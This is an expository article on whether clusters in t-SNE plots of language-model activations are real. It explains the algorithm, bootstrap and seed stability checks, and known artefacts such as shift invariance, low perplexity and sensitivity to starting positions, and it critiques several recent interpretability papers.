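# Checking by resampling whether clusters in t-SNE plots of model activations are real

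## What a t-SNE plot of activations shows and what a stability check asks

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, is a method for drawing data with many dimensions as a scatter plot in two. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it and tried it on images of handwritten digits, where the ten digits came out as almost perfectly separate groups of points. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models now make the same kind of plot. They run a set of texts through a model, record the numbers it computes along the way, and plot one point per text or per word. The points often fall into visible clusters, and papers commonly take those clusters for categories that the model has learned.

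In a stability check, the analyst remakes the plot with different random starting positions or a new sample drawn from the original texts, then measures whether the same points still group together. The meaning of the result depends on what data went into the plot and how t-SNE plotted it.

### From a model to a table of activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token, and the vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Some current models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). In the models that paper covers, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

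t-SNE needs a table with one row per point and one column per coordinate. To build it, the analyst has to pick a layer and decide how to get a single vector out of each text. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a study of grid puzzles, the researchers extracted vectors at several layers once the model had processed three worked examples of a puzzle. They then subtracted the mean over all tasks at each layer. (This last step makes no difference to t-SNE in its usual form, because subtracting the same vector from every row leaves all distances between rows unchanged.) Another common method is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens in the text.

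The choice of texts matters as much. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to continue the patterns of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a local rule. For each stage of the model, they built a table of 6,400 rows and 128 columns, with 800 rows for each of eight neighbourhood patterns. The rows came from 6,000 sequences, so at least some sequences supplied more than one row, and rows from the same sequence are not independent.

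### How t-SNE makes the layout

Most analysts first compress the table with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps the leading ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30. The documentation of scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, suggests about 50.

The algorithm then converts distances into affinities. For a point $i$ with row $x_i$, the affinity to point $j$ is

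$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ determines how far the neighbourhood of point $i$ reaches. The affinities from point $i$ add up to 1, so each one measures how near point $j$ is to $i$ compared with all the other points, not in absolute terms.

Users do not set the bandwidths. They set one number, the perplexity, and a binary search finds for each point separately the $\sigma_i$ that satisfies

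$$2^{H(P_i)} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which grows as the weight spreads over more points. If a point gave equal weight to $k$ neighbours and none to the rest, its perplexity would be $k$. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours, and give 5 to 50 as the typical range.

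Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a bandwidth of 1, the affinities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.72. With a bandwidth of 2, they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 2.79. If the user sets the perplexity to 2, the search returns a bandwidth of about 1.16. If all three distances then double, the search returns twice that bandwidth and the same affinities, so the affinities don't show that the point's surroundings have become sparser.

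Affinities are not yet symmetric, since $j$ may be among the nearest neighbours of an outlying point $i$ while $i$ is nowhere near the top of the list for $j$. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This guarantees every point, including outliers, a total weight of more than $1/(2n)$. Otherwise, an outlier could have tiny affinities to every other point, and its position in the layout would hardly affect the result.

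Each point also has a position $y_i$ in the two-dimensional layout, and the algorithm computes similarities between positions with a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, and it falls off with distance far more slowly than the Gaussian in the first formula. t-SNE uses different distributions because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from each other, but in a plane only three can. t-SNE's predecessor used a Gaussian for both the original space and the plot, and the many weak attractions between moderately distant points pulled everything towards the centre and closed the gaps between groups. The heavy tail lets t-SNE draw moderately distant points much farther apart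 than they are, so the white space around a cluster comes partly from the choice of formula and partly from the data.

The algorithm looks for positions that minimise the mismatch between the two sets of numbers, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE's loss penalizes a layout heavily for drawing two close neighbours far apart, because a large $p_{ij}$ is then paired with a small $q_{ij}$, but only lightly for drawing two distant points close together. A layout with a low loss therefore keeps neighbours together, but the distances between its clusters may mean very little.

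Gradient descent does the minimising. It moves every point a small step at a time against the gradient

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the gradient of SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, to a set of springs, and the comparison also helps explain t-SNE. Two points attract each other if their affinity exceeds their similarity in the layout, and repel each other if it is lower.

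The 2008 version of t-SNE starts gradient descent from positions drawn at random from a very narrow Gaussian around the origin. Since version 1.2, scikit-learn has by default started from a PCA projection of the data instead. Both begin with early exaggeration, a phase that multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 iterations, while scikit-learn defaults to a factor of 12 for 250 iterations. The inflated affinities pull neighbours into tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them, so the clumps can move past each other into a better overall arrangement. The cost function still has many local minima, and the scikit-learn documentation warns that different initialisations can give different results.

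McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) presented UMAP as a faster alternative to t-SNE. Like t-SNE, it computes neighbour weights from the data and moves points in the plane until the weights there match. However, it does not normalise the weights over the whole dataset, and it replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a cross-entropy that adds an explicit term for pairs that are not neighbours.

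### How recent papers read the plots

Papers from 2025 and 2026 rely on these layouts to different degrees. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) presents t-SNE plots for every layer of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, alongside PCA and UMAP plots. It interprets them as showing that texts cluster by language near the input and the output and mix in between. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets UMAP clusters in the final layers of three models as distinct semantic and syntactic categories.

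In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) used both t-SNE plots and a linear probe to examine activations from three models of the GPT-2 family (distilgpt2, gpt2 and gpt2-medium, from smallest to largest). They gave the models prompts for sentiment classification, addition and question answering, mean-pooled the final layer, and ran t-SNE at a perplexity of 3, below the usual range. In the plots they found "a clear progression" with size, from partial overlap in distilgpt2 to well-separated clusters in gpt2-medium. They also trained the probe, a simple classifier, to predict the task from the activations. Its accuracy, averaged over ten splits of the data, was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium.

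Raja and Vats take the probe as support for the plots, but the two match only on which model ranks first. The plots rank gpt2 above distilgpt2, and the probe reverses that order. The probe figures also look noisy, since gpt2-medium approaches 90% in its final layers when the experiment is run layer by layer. A second set of plots in the same paper, with four tasks and a perplexity of 5, leads to nearly the opposite reading. In these plots, distilgpt2's clusters are "generally compact and well-separated", while gpt2-medium shows gradual transitions between tasks, which Raja and Vats interpret as a sign of richer and more abstract representations. Because the tasks and the perplexity changed together, the plots can't show which change caused the reversal. Another problem is that Raja and Vats count both tight and loose clusters in favour of the largest model.

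*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) uses a larger and more carefully built table. BERT is a language model from 2018 that linguists still often study. Liu and Wu collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four English constructions, including the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the way construction ("He fought his way to the top"). For each sentence and layer, they took the 768-number vector of the special token that BERT uses to represent a whole sentence, then ran t-SNE at a perplexity of 30.

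The evidence for the four constructions themselves does not depend on the plot. Linear probes identify the construction with more than 90% accuracy from the second layer on, compared with 25% by chance. A distance-based separation score, where 0 means chance-level overlap and more negative values mean better separation, is best at layer 4, at about -0.072. This is close to zero, but a classifier can find a direction that divides the classes even when average distances within and between them differ only slightly.

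Liu and Wu go further and interpret structure inside the clusters. They report that the ditransitive cluster may split into two or more parts in layers 4 to 6. In their results section, they offer verb classes as a potential explanation, along with other lexical and syntactic features. In their discussion section, they describe the parts as clusters "corresponding to verb classes like give-type vs. tell-type", but they don't support this step with a probe or a separation score. A split caused by how they collected the sentences would look just as neat. Half of the ditransitive sentences come from a British corpus and half from an American one. The American search pattern required a pronoun right after the verb, while the British one also accepted a proper noun.

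Kazemian and colleagues are more cautious with their own plots. They publish their full settings (PCA to 50 dimensions, perplexity 30, PCA initialization, 1,000 iterations, random seed 42) and call the plots qualitative. They write that visible clusters need not reflect the original representation, and that a lack of clusters does not show that the information is absent. They rely on linear probes for quantitative evidence.

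Related work on text embeddings suggests that this caution is warranted. An earlier paper reported that when many language models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applied several clustering methods to 12 topics, and every method selected more than two clusters. When a language model labelled 750 answers by the image they used, one image dominated, followed by a long tail of rarer ones. These data were embeddings of the answers' text rather than model activations, but the inference from a picture of groups to a number of categories is the same.

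### The bootstrap on a simple average

Raja and Vats repeated their probe ten times but report no such repetition for their plots. Liu and Wu report none for theirs either. Collecting new texts many times takes a lot of work, and statisticians have a standard substitute. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) considered the general problem of using one random sample from an unknown distribution to estimate how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample. He proposed treating the observed data as the whole population and sampling from them.

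In a constructed example, one coordinate of an activation has the values 2, 4, 4, 7 and 8 on five prompts, with an average of 5. A bootstrap sample is five values drawn from these with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. One such sample is 8, 2, 8, 4 and 7, with an average of 5.8. The spread of the averages from a thousand such samples estimates how far the original average would typically move if someone collected five new prompts. For an average, this spread can also be calculated without simulation. The squared deviations from 5 add up to 24, so their mean is 4.8. Dividing that by the sample size gives a variance of 0.96, or a standard error of 0.98. The textbook formula divides 24 by four instead of five, which gives a standard error of 1.10. The difference between the two results shrinks as the sample grows.

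The simulation is useful when no such formula is available. Efron tried it on the median of 13 normally distributed values, using it to estimate the expected value of a scaled version of the median's absolute error. The true value was 0.95, and the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 over 200 trials.

All of this assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Five prompts picked at random from a large collection satisfy that assumption. Five tokens from one prompt are not independent, so a bootstrap that treats them as separate draws will usually make the average look more certain than it is. It also matters which population the observations are drawn from. Liu and Wu deliberately sampled from fiction, and resampling their 800 sentences cannot imitate a sample of newspaper text.

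t-SNE adds a further complication because the statistic is a picture. The analyst cannot subtract one layout from another, as they could with two averages, so they also need a rule for deciding whether a cluster in one layout is the same cluster as in another.

### Three questions behind the word "stable"

To ask whether a cluster is stable is to ask several things at once, and they call for different experiments.

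One stability check is to rerun t-SNE with another random seed and see whether the cluster returns. The activations stay the same and only the starting positions change, so this tests the optimisation. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running the method several times and keeping the best layout, because the aim is "to see the structure in the training data, not to generalize". That reasoning suits the exploration of a fixed dataset, but it doesn't support a claim about what a model has learned, which extends beyond the prompts in the dataset. The current scikit-learn default also derives the starting positions from the data, so a new seed changes almost nothing and the runs agree almost automatically unless the user switches to random starts.

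The bootstrap checks whether the cluster returns when the texts vary and the model stays fixed. A cluster that depends on a handful of unusual prompts should break up or vanish in many of the resamples, even if it appears with every seed.

The remaining question is validity, which is whether the rows in the table form separated groups before t-SNE is applied. Resampling alone can't answer it. Every run computes affinities in the same way and uses the same heavy-tailed formula, so t-SNE may well introduce the same distortion each time. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same clustered layout can come from strongly separated data and from data with hardly any separation.

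Different checks could give different results for the ditransitive sub-clusters in BERT. Running t-SNE ten times from random starts would show whether the split depends on one particular run. Resampling the 200 sentences would show whether it depends on a few of them. Checking whether there is a gap at all would require comparing distances between the two halves in the original 768 dimensions. Even a split that passed all three checks could reflect which of the two corpora each sentence came from rather than the difference between giving and telling. The bootstrap would not reveal this, because nearly every resample would contain sentences from both corpora and so reproduce the split.

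## How t-SNE can draw clusters that the activations do not have

t-SNE itself could also have caused the split in BERT's ditransitive cluster. The method can create a gap in a layout, or widen a small one, both when it turns distances into affinities and when gradient descent moves the points. It can also merge real groups and hide outliers.

### A constant added to every squared distance

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged, just as doubling the distances does. It matters more, because it changes the ratios between distances. Lee and Verleysen pointed out the property in 2011, and Bergam and colleagues build their theorems about exaggerated clusters on it. The proof takes one line. With the enlarged distances, the affinity of point $i$ to point $j$ is

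$$\frac{\exp\left(-(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(-(\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)} = p_{j|i}$$

The factor containing $C$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The old bandwidth therefore still gives the same affinities and perplexity. Only one bandwidth matches a given perplexity, so the binary search finds the same one again. All later steps depend on the data only through the affinities, so the same starting positions lead to the same layout.

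Data with the enlarged distances always exist. One way to build them is to give each point a new coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C$ to their squared distance.

In a constructed example with two groups, the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.639 and 31.686 and lowers the silhouette score to about 0.0015. By that measure the groups are barely separated, yet t-SNE draws the same two clusters with the same white space between them.

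Bergam and colleagues' Theorem 3 generalises the example. For any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset of the same size whose average silhouette score is that fraction of the original score, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible end points for both datasets at every perplexity. An end point is a layout where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent can stop there. A corollary shows that, for two groups of equal size, a layout with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

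Conversely, Theorem 5 shows that any two layouts t-SNE can reach with a given number of points, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances agree, pair by pair, to within 1% or any smaller margin. The proof shrinks and shifts both datasets until all their distances are nearly equal, which changes neither layout. To illustrate, Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, perturbed them within a 1% margin in various ways, and got very different plots.

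The search for bandwidths makes t-SNE very sensitive to small differences between distances. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) analyse a version with one fixed bandwidth, applied to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, where nearly all distances are about the same. In this case, the layout with the lowest loss puts almost all the points in a tiny ball. They note that at an ordinary perplexity of 30, the search shrinks the bandwidths, which magnifies the small differences between distances.

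The extreme cases in the theorems need engineered distances, but milder exaggeration can occur without them. No model's activations give each text a coordinate of its own. The nearest natural equivalent is random noise across many dimensions, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled from two Gaussian distributions in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the plots hardly changed even as the distances became more alike. But noise never adds exactly the same amount to each pair. In BERT's 768 dimensions, Gaussian noise that adds 1,000 on average would vary by about 51 from pair to pair, which would hide the difference of 3 in the constructed example.

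A shift also preserves the order of the distances. Each point keeps the same nearest neighbours, so a classifier that labels points by their neighbours would do equally well on both datasets. Shift invariance therefore undermines claims about how distinct two groups are much more than claims about which points belong together. Resampling does not help show how distinct the groups are, because a subsample of the shifted data has the same affinities as the same subsample of the original.

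Compressing the data with PCA first breaks the exact invariance but leaves most of the problem. Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions and still found datasets with similar plots but very different silhouette scores. UMAP also lacks the exact invariance, but when they ran it on single-cell data and a near-equidistant imitation of that data, it separated the clusters in both plots, though their positions differed.

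### Overlapping groups pulled apart

A second mechanism works on points that lie between groups. PCA gives a formula that sends any input to a position, so one can ask where a point halfway between two groups would land. t-SNE has no such formula, because it places all its points jointly. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, supply an approximate one, which they call the leave-one-out map. They take a finished layout, freeze it, add one new input $x$, and look for the position $y$ that minimises the part of the loss that involves the new point:

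$$L(y; x) = 2\sum_{i} v_i(x)\log\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y\rVert^2\right) + \log\left(Z_0 + 2\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + \lVert y_i - y\rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is the affinity between the new input and point $i$, and $Z_0$ is the total similarity among the frozen points. The first term pulls the new point towards the frozen points it has affinity to, and the second pushes it away from every frozen point.

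The approximation assumes that adding one point barely moves the others. Liu and colleagues checked this by rerunning t-SNE from the finished layout with one point added. The relative change was 0.068 for 1,000 points from two Gaussians and 0.034 for 5,000. For image features from a neural network, it was about 0.04 at both sizes.

They then sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians in the plane. An ordinary scatter plot would show the overlap, since the data are already two-dimensional, but t-SNE drew the two groups as separate clusters. To see why, Liu and colleagues moved a new input along the straight line from one centre to the other and tracked its best position in the layout. Near the middle, the loss has two minima, one in each cluster. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, the deeper minimum switches from one cluster to the other, and the point jumps across the gap. Inputs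 from the middle of the line therefore end up at the edge of one cluster or the other.

The heavy-tailed formula explains why the layout can leave a gap between clusters. In the gradient, the pull between two points is proportional to their affinity times $r/(1 + r^2)$, where $r$ is their distance in the layout. Beyond a distance of 1, the pull weakens as the distance grows. Suppose one cluster sits at −10 on a line and another at 10, and a new point at position 1 has equal affinity to both. The right-hand cluster is 9 away and pulls with a strength of 9/82, or 0.110. The left-hand cluster is 11 away and pulls with a strength of 11/122, or 0.090. The point moves right, which strengthens the pull to the right. It would move right even if its affinity to the left-hand cluster were 20% higher.

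Liu and colleagues prove a general version for two balanced clusters that lie far apart in the layout, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Close to the midpoint, and up to small errors, the force on a new point is

$$\frac{y_{\parallel} - y_{\perp}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} + \frac{\varepsilon\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where $y_{\parallel}$ is the part of the point's position along the line between the clusters, $y_{\perp}$ is the part at right angles to it, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much more affinity the point has to the first cluster. The signs give the result: the force draws the point onto the line and then drives it outward along the line. The midpoint is a saddle, and a point can balance there but not settle.

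The same thing happens to features from a neural network. Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, for a standard set of photographs. The well-separated clusters in the plot included images that the classifier could not clearly assign to one category. The researchers then added pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classifier's categories, and t-SNE put some of them in the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. A reader of that plot would wrongly conclude that the network had clearly categorized these images.

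A perturbation score can help find such points without labels. It measures the largest move in the layout when one input is shifted by a fixed length, both ways, along each of the three leading principal directions. The score ranked misplaced texture images above ordinary ones about 75% of the time on average over three clusters, where 50% would be chance, so it is useful but far from decisive. Resampling can give a similar warning if the borderline points change sides from one run to the next, though the white space between the clusters will appear each time.

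### Small fragments at low perplexity

Liu and colleagues found a different pattern when the perplexity was too low. The loss for a new point then has many shallow minima scattered over the plane instead of two deep ones. Points get stuck in these minima and form small, tight groups in arbitrary places. At a perplexity of 5, their two-Gaussian data broke into many such groups.

With 421 mouse stem cells, a perplexity of 3 produced many spurious groups. Liu and colleagues recommend about 25 for these data, based on a second diagnostic, the singularity score, which measures how far a point moves in the layout when its input changes slightly. When the perplexity is too low, points with high scores are scattered across the layout. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall steeply and then level off, and the recommended setting is at or above the perplexity where they level off. The median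 correlation between neighbour distances in the data and in the layout was 0.56 at a perplexity of 25, compared with 0.50 at 3.

Raja and Vats used perplexities of 3 and 5 for their plots of GPT-2 activations. Their sample and data differ from the mouse cells, so the comparison doesn't show whether their clusters are real, but fragments are a serious possibility at these settings. Fragments in arbitrary places should scatter when the data change, so resampling is better suited to exposing this artefact than any other.

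t-SNE can still split connected data into separate clusters when the perplexity is high. Liu and colleagues also ran it at a perplexity of 150 on 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and the plot showed the sheet as two disconnected pieces. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (Huang, Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure with a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, which t-SNE and UMAP separated into false clusters although its parts are connected.

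### The starting positions

t-SNE moves points by gradient descent from their starting positions, so two clusters that start on opposite sides of the plot may stay there. In 2019, Becht and colleagues reported that UMAP preserves the large-scale arrangement of single-cell data better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, traced the difference to the points' starting positions. The t-SNE programs in that comparison started from random positions, while UMAP started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that gives a rough map of the data. In Kobak and Linderman's tests, the two methods did equally poorly from random starts and equally well from informative ones.

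Their finding concerns which clusters lie near which. In a plot of activations from a random start, two neighbouring clusters need not be more alike than two clusters at opposite corners. This undermines the common inference that a model represents, say, verbs of giving and verbs of sending as similar because their clusters are next to each other. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, also answer the objection that a PCA start imposes its own arrangement. They argue that if anything adds artificial structure, it is the random start, since the arrangement of the clusters often depends strongly on the seed.

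Starting positions can also split a single group. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes a rerun of UMAP from random positions that split natural killer cells, a type of blood cell, into groups on opposite sides of a larger cluster. The separated groups shared many neighbours in the original data, so the gap between them was artificial.

Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran t-SNE on two datasets with no clusters. The first was a square grid of 400 evenly spaced points, which they ran from nine random starts. Two of the layouts twisted the grid into two well-separated pieces, and all nine had smaller splits. The second was 2,000 points along a straight line in three dimensions. From a random start, t-SNE broke the line into many separate strands, and the breaks fell in different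 places when the start changed. Both experiments used low perplexities (4 for the grid and 5 for the line), so the fragmenting effect of low perplexity probably contributed.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, reported that a standard t-SNE program failed to recover a line at its default settings. They attribute the failure to early exaggeration, the first phase of the algorithm, which contracts the randomly placed points into a tangle. Different stretches of the line interlock, and the second phase can't separate them. A much larger exaggeration factor with a smaller step size recovered the line from a random start.

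Haridas and Murray's line also shows a risk in keeping the lowest-loss layout of several runs, as van der Maaten and Hinton advise. Without a constant that depends only on the data, the loss was −5.482 from the random start and −5.476 from a PCA start, so the rule would select the layout from the random start, even though the PCA layout kept more of the line in one piece. The straight line had a much higher loss, −1.123, but Haridas and Murray projected it into the plane without adjusting its scale, so a stretched line might have a lower loss.

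A bootstrap can miss this kind of artefact if every run starts from a PCA projection, even though starting this way makes the layouts more faithful in most of these examples.

### One point in the middle, and outliers at the edge

t-SNE can hide clusters as well as invent them. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added a single point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

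This happens because, in high-dimensional space, points from the same Gaussian are farther from each other than from its centre. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two such points is about 4,000, while the squared distance from each point to the centre is only about 2,000. As long as the two Gaussians are not too far apart, the overall mean is therefore every point's nearest neighbour.

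A constructed calculation shows how much affinity it attracts. Let 400 points all be equally far from one another, let an extra point lie closer to each of them, and set the perplexity to 30. If a point gives a share $w$ of its affinity to the central point and divides the rest evenly among the other 399, the perplexity condition is

$$-w\log_2 w - (1-w)\log_2(1-w) + (1-w)\log_2 399 = \log_2 30$$

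The solution is $w \approx 0.55$, so more than half of every point's affinity goes to the added central point, and about 0.1% goes to each of its other neighbours. The central point's share grows as the perplexity falls and reaches 100% at a perplexity of 1. For that limiting case, Bergam and colleagues prove that a single added point can make two datasets indistinguishable to t-SNE, even though one has a silhouette score of 0 for every grouping and the other has a score of at least 0.42 for one grouping.

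This result is in tension with the leave-one-out map's assumption that one extra point has little effect. Both results can hold, because Liu and colleagues tested their assumption on typical data and started each rerun from the finished layout, while Bergam and colleagues chose the most damaging position they could find for the extra point. A single central point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several central points changed UMAP's clusters considerably.

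Bergam and colleagues also tried this on vectors from RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers, and t-SNE separated the topics. They then added 220 artificial points, about one for every ten articles, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten randomly chosen articles. This blurred the topics badly in the t-SNE layout. The silhouette score, measured on the original articles against their true topics, fell by about half, although the articles' vectors had not changed.

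Many interpretability studies average activations, which can create such points without anyone adding them deliberately. For example, mean pooling over a long text that mixes several subjects may well produce a vector near the middle of the data. Leaving out different texts on each run would show whether the plot depends on a few of them, but this check would be less informative if a tenth of the texts produced such vectors.

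Distant outliers have nearly the opposite effect. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 far-off points to the news articles instead, the topic clusters remained visible and the outliers blended in with them. t-SNE gives even remote points a minimum total affinity, so each outlier has to sit near something. An outlier's separation can be measured as the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of the region those points cover. By their Theorem 9, for large datasets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in any finished layout with a width of at least 1, even if it was a million in the data. In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2.

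In one example from fraud detection, with 5,050 records of which 50 were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent cases apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. An analyst looking for a few anomalous prompts in a t-SNE plot of activations would face the same problem. Resampling would not reveal the outliers, because every t-SNE run has the same limit.

### What t-SNE provably gets right

Two theorems suggest that the clusters in a t-SNE plot still have some value as evidence. In one, Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration each cluster in the data contracts exponentially fast in the layout, down to a small size that depends on how much affinity its points have to other clusters. The result covers standard settings up to roughly 20,000 points. The proof does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, though they argue that this is extremely unlikely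 from a random start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, showed that when clusters are sufficiently uniform and well separated, t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably produces a layout in which any two points of the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from a point outside it. They assume that no cluster is very small and that each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$. Within a cluster, every squared distance must be at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point must have a squared distance of at most $b$ to at least 51% of the others. Between two clusters, every squared distance must be at least $1 + \gamma\log n$ times the larger of their two values of $b$. A larger $\gamma$ allows the clusters to be less uniform but requires a wider gap between them.

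The theorem requires little separation between clusters. For spherical Gaussians in $d$ dimensions with a variance of 1 in each direction, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the points lie about $d^{1/2}$ from their own centre. In a constructed case with 768 dimensions and centres 10 apart, squared distances average 1,536 within a group and 1,636 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.03. But the groups are ten standard deviations apart along the line joining their centres, so a linear probe would separate them almost perfectly. The theorem does not specify its constants, so we can't use it to confirm that a distance of 10 is enough. White space between these groups in a t-SNE plot would exaggerate their distance apart, but the groups would be real. Liu and Wu similarly report a separation score near zero and probes scoring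 above 90%.

t-SNE's sensitivity to small differences lets it find faint groups as well as exaggerate gaps. The shifted example from earlier, with squared distances of 1,001 within groups and 1,004 between them, satisfies the conditions of Arora and colleagues if $\gamma$ is small enough (below about 0.0004 for 1,000 points). Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters by affinities, so their theorem gives the same result for the original and the shifted data.

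Neither guarantee supports the inference interpreters usually want to make, from clusters in the plot to clusters in the data. Arora and colleagues proved the converse, that clusters in the data lead to clusters in the plot. Linderman and Steinerberger offer a way to reason back from the plot when the exaggeration factor is large, but only to clusters in the affinities. They also caution against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to confirm each other, since t-SNE in the exaggeration phase behaves like a spectral method.

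Li and Mossel also object that the proofs cover only the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and that most of them require an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas common software keeps it fixed. In their experiments, the layout changed considerably after that phase. One test used 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, with a wide band around the equator removed to leave two caps. The finished t-SNE plot correctly showed the caps as two separate clusters, but the arrangement of points inside each cap bore no visible relation to their original positions. If activations behave similarly, the boundary between BERT's four constructions is more trustworthy than any pattern inside the ditransitive cluster.

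### The dispute over whether the plots are useful

Biologists have argued for years about how to use such plots in practice. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) contend that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data heavily, and that the resulting plots are "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses". They wrote a program that forces cell data into the outline of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

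Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to preserve. They instead checked whether neighbouring cells had the same type, which was true more than 90% of the time in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a two-dimensional PCA plot. Every method recovered fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data, but t-SNE and UMAP mostly replaced the missing ones with other cells of the same type.

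One objection is that the cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. To address this, Lause and colleagues used simulated cells whose true types they knew. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while the other two methods did not.

Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Both sides accept this result, but they disagree most sharply about how to explain it. Lause and colleagues take it as a sign that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide, and that a good plot perhaps should not preserve them. Shift invariance suggests an explanation less favorable to the plots, that the method would have raised the scores however weak the original separation was. The 768-dimensional example shows that both explanations can hold for the same data.

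Lause and colleagues tested whether points with a known label end up together, so their results support plots of activations that an analyst colours by task or by construction. Those results give much less support to a new category that someone noticed in the plot and then named, like the give-type and tell-type verbs in BERT. Lause and colleagues recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, advise against any quantitative analysis of the layout, and want every finding checked in the original high-dimensional data. Chari and Pachter would agree on that last point.

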